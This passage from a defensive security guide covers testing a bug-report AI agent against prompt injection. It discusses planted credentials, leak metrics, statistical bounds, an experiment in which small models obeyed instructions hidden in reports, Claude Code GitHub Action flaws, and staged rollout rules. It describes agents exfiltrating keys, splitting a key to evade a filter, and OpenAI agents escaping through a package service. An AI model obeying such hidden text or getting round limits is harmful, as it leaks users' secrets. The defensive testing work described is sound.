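Dragos recommends that companies using a router name the providers they accept, turn off automatic switching to backup providers, and check that privacy settings really change where requests go. It advises against reseller marketplaces. If the bug-report company allows only one provider for crash-log summaries, the job may fail when that provider is busy, but a late summary does little harm.

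Buying directly from the company that runs the model avoids the router and the reseller. Dragos considers this the least exposed way to use an outside service, though the provider can still suffer a breach or share data under its own agreements. A direct contract also lets the customer hold the provider to its commitments. OpenRouter signs data processing agreements only with customers on its enterprise plan, so a small company on an ordinary account may have only the standard terms.

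Special hardware can reduce what a provider can read. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a protected machine produces a signed certificate showing what code it runs, which the customer can check before sending it an encrypted prompt. Phala sells only this kind of service, but its attacker still got in through a server without the full protections. NEAR AI (2026) reported a break-in on 8 November in which the intruder could have watched requests running in its confidential mode. Running an open model on the company's own machine avoids outside providers altogether. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own model makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

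These measures reduce the number of people who could read a secret in the prompt, but keeping the secret out of the prompt protects it from all of them and usually costs less. The bug-report company can delete the unused cloud key from the agent's job, and once the model has chosen an action, a proxy can add any credential the agent needs. Secrets in crash logs are harder to keep out, because a customer may paste in a password the company has never seen. The harness can replace anything that looks like a credential before each model call, though it will miss unusual formats.

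A router can add a provider, or a provider can start forwarding requests, without any change on the customer's side. Dragos therefore advises developers to keep planting fake credentials in their prompts and to treat any use of one as an incident.

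## Scoring the runs, fixing the leaks and deciding on rollout

After a batch of injection tests, someone has to use the records to make a decision about the agent. Suppose the bug-report company's testers wrote six hostile paragraphs, ran each one ten times in the text of a bug report, and ran a harmless control beside every one. The hostile text reached the model in all 60 runs. In 9 of them the agent tried to send out the planted cloud key, and in 2 the key reached a comment anyone could have read.

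### What to count

The attempt rate, which includes blocked tool calls, is 9 of 60, or 15%. The delivery rate, which counts only secrets that reached somewhere an outsider could read them, is 2 of 60, or about 3%. Testers should leave out any run in which the hostile text never reached the model. If a fault had kept the text from the model in 15 of the 60 runs, the attempt rate would have been 9 of 45, or 20%.

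The collector accepts everything, so a web request that reaches it counts as a delivery only if the production network would have let the same request out.

Ordinary-task success is the share of control runs in which the agent does its job, here choosing the right labels and asking a sensible question. An agent that ignored every report would leak nothing, so the two leak rates mean little without this figure. Testers can also calculate it for the runs with hostile text to see how easily a stranger can stop the agent from working.

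A false alarm is an alert or a blocked action in a run where no secret was about to leak. Even a low false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Chauhan and Revankar's full detection system caught 94% of attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. If one bug report in 1,000 were hostile, a detector with those rates would raise about 19 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the people reading the alerts might soon stop taking them seriously.

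Time to detection runs from when the secret reaches the exit until someone who can act sees the alert. Testers should use their own search to find every delivery, then check which ones the production alarms caught and how quickly. The search itself can't measure detection time because it is more thorough than anything the company runs in production. Time to revocation runs from the alert until the key stops working, which an engineer confirms by trying to log in with it.

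| Measure | Invented result for the bug-report agent |
|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Delivery rate | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| Ordinary-task success, control runs | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Ordinary-task success, runs with hostile text | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| False alarms, control runs | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Time to detection | 4 minutes in one case, 15 hours in the other |
| Time to revocation | 25 minutes and 40 minutes |

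The two detection times average about seven and a half hours, which describes neither case. With so few deliveries, the team should report each time separately and look into the slow one. Even the fast case left the key usable for 29 minutes, and when keys have been planted on GitHub, strangers have tried them within minutes.

### Why attempts and deliveries need separate counts

In four of the seven failed attempts, the agent tried to send the key in a web request that the production firewall would refuse. In the other three, it put the key in a comment and a filter blocked the comment. The two successful attempts also used comments, but the agent had split the key over two lines and the filter missed it. The filter was the only barrier between the key and the public, and it performed poorly, stopping three of the five comments.

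The 3.3% delivery rate depended heavily on the firewall, so a team also needs the attempt rate to see what could leak if the firewall changed. If an engineer later opened the firewall so that the agent could read documentation on the web, the same model behaviour could produce six deliveries in 60 runs, or 10%.

The attempt rate cannot replace the delivery rate either. It overstates the current risk when a reliable limit stops every attempt, and it misses leaks that don't involve the model, such as the Clawsights theft.

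### What a number of runs can prove

An attacker can try more than once, so even a 2% leak rate per report can make a leak likely. If p is the probability that one hostile report causes a leak, the chance that k independent reports cause no leaks is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2% and 100 reports, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. At the 3.3% rate the testers observed, it is about 97%.

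If an agent's true leak rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, so a batch with no leaks does not show that p is zero. The usual convention is to find the p at which that chance is 5% and treat any higher rate as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 hostile reports at that rate |
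|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 63% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

(Other methods give slightly different bounds. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives about 16% for 20 clean runs.)

The bound is the highest plausible leak rate given the result, and the true rate may be far lower. But to be confident that the chance of any leak across 100 hostile reports is at most 5%, a company would need nearly 6,000 clean runs. Few teams will do that after every change. When the secret is valuable, it makes more sense to take it out of the agent's reach than to try to prove through repeated tests that the agent will never leak it.

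The bug-report agent leaked in two of its 60 runs, so the formula for zero leaks does not apply. Testers can use the same reasoning to find the leak rate at which two or fewer leaks in 60 runs would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is about 10%, three times the observed rate.

### When the runs are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but ten runs of the same paragraph are not. Suppose the fourth paragraph produced seven of the nine attempts and both deliveries, the second produced the other two attempts, and the remaining four produced nothing. The average delivery rate of 3.3% then doesn't match the rate for any of the six paragraphs. For the fourth paragraph the rate is 2 in 10, and an attacker who sent it ten times would have about an 89% chance of getting the key.

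A clean batch has the same weakness. If every repeat of a paragraph gave the same result as the first, 60 clean runs of six paragraphs would count as only six runs. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, instead of 4.9%. Real repeats usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of runs as n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per wording and r measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten repeats per wording and r at 0.5, the 60 runs count as about 11, and the bound is about 24%. In Rahman and Kim's tests, some paraphrases of an attack always worked and others never did, so r can be high.

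Testers should therefore spend most of their runs on new wordings. They need to repeat each wording a few times to notice an attack that works only some of the time, but they learn almost nothing about the other wordings from the 299th repeat of one.

The same average leak rate can also mean very different risks, depending on how the attacker chooses wordings. Suppose one wording in 50 always works and the rest never do, for an average leak rate of 2%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 2% chance of success. If the attacker picks a new wording at random each time, the chance is 87%. An attacker who already knows the right wording needs only one report.

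The formula does not apply to an adaptive attack, because the attacker learns from each failure and p changes from one try to the next. The company's wordings are not a random sample of what such an attacker would write, and more runs don't change that. An honest report would describe the adaptive round, for example as "no delivery in 300 tries by a tester who could read the agent's comments and knew about the filter". Reporting "a leak rate below 1%" would claim too much.

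### Model scores against enforced limits

These figures could be used in two kinds of release rule. One sets a minimum score for the model, such as 90% resistance to hostile instructions. The other requires the software around the model to stop a leak when the model obeys them. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) reports an October experiment that can be used to compare the two.

Mikhalev ran six small open models as agents on a group of servers with no internet access. Each model attempted fifteen tasks three times each, with fixed random seeds so that others could repeat the runs. Some tasks were ordinary office work, and others involved quarterly reports containing hidden instructions. The agents could send email, but a tool server checked every request and accepted only addresses inside the company.

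| Model | Ordinary tasks done | Hidden instructions obeyed | Tries to send outside | Unrequested emails inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 18 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 13 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 17 of 18 | 3 of 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 18 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 7 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 18 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 5 | 0 |

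None of the six got data out of the company or deleted a record. The tool server blocked all 23 attempts to send email outside the company.

Mikhalev then applied a typical score rule, requiring at least 90% for resistance and 75% for ordinary tasks. Only Ministral and MiniCPM passed. But the one time a hidden instruction fooled MiniCPM, it tried to send the quarterly report to an outside auditor, and only the tool server prevented a leak. Qwen3.5 was the only model that ignored every hidden instruction, but the rule rejected it because it failed too many ordinary tasks. Mikhalev says those failures had nothing to do with the model.

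Twelve tries are also too few for such a rule. A model that fails once scores 92% and passes, but a second failure lowers its score to 83% and gets it rejected. A model that obeyed one hidden instruction in five would still pass about 27% of the time by luck, even if the tries were independent. They probably weren't, because the twelve tries came from only four tasks, with three tries at each.

A score for injection resistance also doesn't measure how an agent handles harmful requests from users. All 18 of Qwen3.5's attempts to send data outside followed its users' requests, including a request to send a customer record to a Gmail address. The tool server refused these too, because it checked the address regardless of who wanted the email sent.

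The case for enforced limits is therefore good, but the zeros come from models with between one and four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. A larger model would probably obey fewer hidden instructions, but it might also be better at finding a way round a limit, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they got out through the package service. The tested models were too weak to look for gaps, so the zeros are not strong evidence that the limits would hold against a more capable model.

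The limits also did not stop models from emailing colleagues whom nobody had asked them to contact. Four of the models sent 47 such emails. Granite 4.0 sent 17 of these, partly because the software running it did not let it write an outside address. When told to copy in an outside auditor, it wrote to an internal address instead. In another run, Mikhalev hid the address rule from Granite, which then tried to send emails outside 37 times, and the tool server refused every time. An internal email may be harmless, but it could also expose salary data to someone with no right to see it or pass the hostile text to another agent.

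The bug-report company can't copy this set-up exactly, because its agent exists to post comments that outsiders read, so checking addresses won't help. Its strongest limit is to keep valuable secrets out of the job, and the next strongest is to restrict what a comment can contain. The score is still useful for choosing between models, and a sudden rise in the attempt rate means the limits will soon have to stop more attempts.

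Engineers can test the limits alone by using a model that refuses nothing. Red Hat's *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026) does this with an OpenClaw agent, using "abliterated" to mean that a model's tendency to refuse has been removed. The bug-report company could do it more simply by replacing the model with a script that makes the tool calls an obedient agent would make. The script reads the variable, puts the key in a comment, tries a web request and edits a workflow file. If the key gets out, the company knows that only the model's behavior was protecting the key.

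### After a planted key gets out

When a test leaks a planted key, the engineers should respond as they would to a real leak. They save the records, revoke the key and check that it no longer works. This takes little effort, and they can compare how long it took with the estimate from the tabletop exercise. If the search turns up a real credential, such as a token that nobody knew was in the copy, the test stops and the incident responders take over.

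Next, the team traces how the key leaked. In the two deliveries, the agent listed its environment variables with the shell, the harness added the list to the model's context, and the model wrote the key into a comment, split across two lines. The filter compared each line separately with the key, so it found no match. The comment tool then posted the text, and the site emailed it to everyone following the report. The team could stop the leak at any of these steps, but some fixes are much stronger than others.

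| Fix | What the company would do | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the secret | Delete the unused cloud key from the job | The job's GitHub token, and anything in the repository's files |
| Narrow the permissions | Take away the shell and keep the search and label tools | Secrets in files that the search tool can read |
| Close the exit | Let the agent choose from a fixed list of questions instead of writing its own | Anything that leaves through logs or other tools |
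| Change the model or the prompt | Add a rule against repeating credentials, or use a more resistant model | The key, if an attacker finds wording that gets past the rule |

The fixes near the top of the table are better because they work whatever the attacker writes. Deleting the cloud key also protects against accidents, faults in the harness and theft at the model provider, and it wouldn't disrupt the agent's work here because no step uses the key. If the agent did need cloud access, the company could give it a short-lived credential that opens only one folder. A better filter would help, but it would belong with the last row because it depends on guessing how the key will look.

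A prompt edit is a reasonable stopgap while someone works on the permissions, but teams shouldn't close the finding because of it. They are often tempted to start with the prompt because they can edit it in a minute.

How the engineers retest depends on the fix. If they deleted the key, they can check the job's environment to confirm that it's gone, and run the script that stands in for the model to confirm that no other step puts it back. They don't need hundreds of agent runs, because the agent can't reveal a key that isn't in its environment.

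A change to the model or prompt only changes the probability of a leak, so the team needs to test it with repeated runs. The failing paragraph had leaked the key in 2 of 10 runs. If the true rate was 20% and the fix did nothing, there would still be about an 11% chance of ten clean reruns. With 14 reruns, that chance falls to about 4%. But the true rate before the fix may have been nearer 5%. In that case, the chance of 14 clean reruns would be almost half even if the fix did nothing, and the team would need 59 to bring it below 5%.

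The testers then vary the case by rewording the paragraph, moving it from the report to a crash log, asking for the key in another form and planting a different secret in the same place. They also repeat the control runs, because a new rule can stop the agent from doing its work. For example, an agent that refuses to quote any line of a settings file may be unable to ask the customer a useful question about the file.

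### A tool that needed several patches

Fixing one attack can leave others open, as happened with Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in build jobs. Researchers at Novee used text in a GitHub issue to run commands on the build machine and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials, and they kept finding ways past the fixes. Underhill reports that Anthropic released multiple patches during the disclosure process before assigning the problem a number in the public catalogue of software flaws.

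INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of that catalogue entry, covers the last of these flaws. The flaw affected every version of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so a company that had installed only the earlier patches was still exposed. The entry rates the flaw's severity as medium, so a company that rushes updates only for severe flaws might have delayed the one that closed the remaining route.

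The flaw was in the harness. Some requests went ahead without approval even when the user had restricted the agent's tools, so the software did not always enforce the limit shown on the settings page. The main weakness of a release rule based on limits is that it is only as reliable as the tests of those limits, and a vendor's documentation cannot replace a test.

On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) described another vulnerability in the same component, in its tool for reading files. An attacker who influenced the agent might use the vulnerability to steer it towards sensitive files on the build machine. A company that had tested only Novee's first attack would not have found this vulnerability.

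The fixes kept falling short partly because all three conditions for a leak remained: a stranger could still influence the agent, the credentials were still on the machine, and the machine could still send data out. Each patch closed one way of connecting them. If all three remain after a repair, a team should expect someone to find another connection and should set aside time to look for it first.

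Google and OpenAI made larger changes after Novee's reports. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed which material its agent trusts when nobody is there to approve its actions, even though the change could break customers' workflows. In OpenAI's repository, hostile instructions could pass from one stage of a workflow to the next in a file that the agent could edit. OpenAI separated the stages and now documents that file as untrusted. This fixed only OpenAI's own repository, and the researchers warned that companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. The bug-report company should therefore check whether its own agent can write to any file that a later run will read as instructions.

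### Tests that passed and agents that failed

Even well-designed tests will miss some failures, and surveys by the news site VentureBeat suggest that this is common. In July, VentureBeat (2026) reported that half of 157 companies had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. Only one in twenty fully trusted automated tests, and the weakness respondents named most often was that the tests did not match real use.

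The later figures vary widely. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, gives 61% for August among companies that test before release. Kota gives 42% for October, with about half of those failures reaching customers, so the share comparable to Plumb's would be near 21%. The August question covered the previous twelve months. If October's did too, companies could hardly have improved so much in two months. It is more likely that the questions or the respondents changed.

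The August survey had only 140 respondents, all readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people who have had a bad experience may be more likely to respond. The surveys count failures of every kind. They are reasonable evidence that passing internal tests often doesn't prevent failures, but poor evidence of the failure rate.

Among companies that use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for production changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, according to Plumb. Kota reports that companies without such approval had far more failures slip past their tests. That may be because reviewers catch mistakes, or because companies that skip review also run more agents and take more risks in general.

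### A rule for the rollout

The bug-report company should write its rule before it sees the results, or the people who want the agent released will find reasons why two leaks are acceptable. The rule might block the rollout if any of these is true:

1. A planted secret reached an exit that an outsider could read, and the path is still open.
2. The job holds a real credential that the agent does not need.
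3. A text filter was the only thing that stopped an attempted leak.
4. A limit failed when engineers tested it with a script or with a model that refuses nothing.
5. The agent did its ordinary work correctly in fewer than 90% of control runs.
6. Nobody has stopped the agent and revoked its credentials in a timed drill.

The 90% threshold is a business decision, and another company might choose a different one. The other conditions need no threshold, so they are harder to dispute. A high attempt rate does not block the rollout by itself, but the team has to be able to name the limit that stopped each attempt.

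The invented results fail the first three conditions. Two planted keys reached the public, the real cloud key is still in the production job, and in three runs only the filter kept the key out of a comment. So the company deletes the cloud key, removes the agent's shell access and replaces free-form comments with a fixed list of questions. The testers leave a planted key in a settings file that the search tool can still read, and run 60 new wordings five times each. Suppose the agent tries to reveal the key in 24 of the 300 runs, an attempt rate of 8%. The delivery rate is zero because none of the listed questions can contain the key.

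If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the delivery rate would be just under 1%. Based on the 60 wordings alone, it would be 4.9%. Both bounds would be too high for a job that holds a valuable key, but they may well be acceptable for a job whose only remaining credential is a short-lived token that can label and comment on reports.

The company can then give the agent its permissions in stages.

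| Stage | What the agent may do | What the team needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read real reports and suggest labels on an internal page | Its suggestions are as good as in the test, and no planted key has raised an alarm |
| 2 | Add labels, and suggest a question for a person to post | Reviewers reliably reject bad suggestions |
| 3 | Post questions from the fixed list without review | An adaptive round finds no way to deliver a planted secret |
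| 4 | Write its own comments | The job holds nothing worth stealing, and the team has tested the new exit from the start |

The network rules apply from the first stage, because an agent that posts nothing could still leak a secret through a web request. A company may also decide never to reach the fourth stage, because better-written comments are a small gain for this agent and they reopen the channel through which the key leaked.

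The second stage relies on human reviewers, so the team should test them too. It can occasionally add an obviously wrong suggestion to the queue, such as a request for the customer's password, and count how many reviewers approve it. A reviewer who approves 200 suggestions a day without rejecting one may in effect have automated the approval, as Khan expects tired developers to do.

If a planted key triggers an alarm in production, the agent should return to the first stage until someone has traced the key's path. Changes to the system can also invalidate a good result, so the rule lists what each kind of change requires.

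| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | The fixed set of attacks, the control runs and an adaptive round |
| New wording in the prompt | The fixed set, with some attacks that the prompt's author has not seen |
| A new tool, skill or permission | The limits, and every entry point and exit that the change adds |
| A new credential in the agent's job, or in a job that shares its cache | Planted keys in the new location |
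| A new version of the harness or of a component it uses | The limits and every case that has ever failed |
| A new provider or route for model calls | Planted secrets sent over that route |
| A newly published attack on the same tool | A harmless version of that attack, and variants of it |

A vendor may change a default setting, or a supplier may update a model under the same name, without any action by the company. Underhill recommends continuing to check an agent's behaviour as software, dependencies and default settings change. The company can pin the version of everything it controls and run the attacks monthly to check the rest.

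Model changes will probably trigger the most work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October survey worked at companies that had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Many companies use gateways that let an engineer switch models by editing one line. For an agent that reads strangers' text, the switch should not take effect until the tests have passed. The build pipeline can enforce this by rejecting any model name that is not on an approved list.

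The delay need not be long compared with the rest of the work. Of the respondents whose companies had swapped a model, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost no extra engineering. The 13% may be the most likely to skip the security tests, since nothing else about the swap forces them to pause and check their work.

Marshall adds that companies often have to return to the old model after a swap goes badly. The old approval still holds only if the prompt, tools and permissions are also restored, which an engineer in a hurry may overlook. The approved list should therefore record each combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions, and an untested mixture of old model and new prompt should start again at the first stage.
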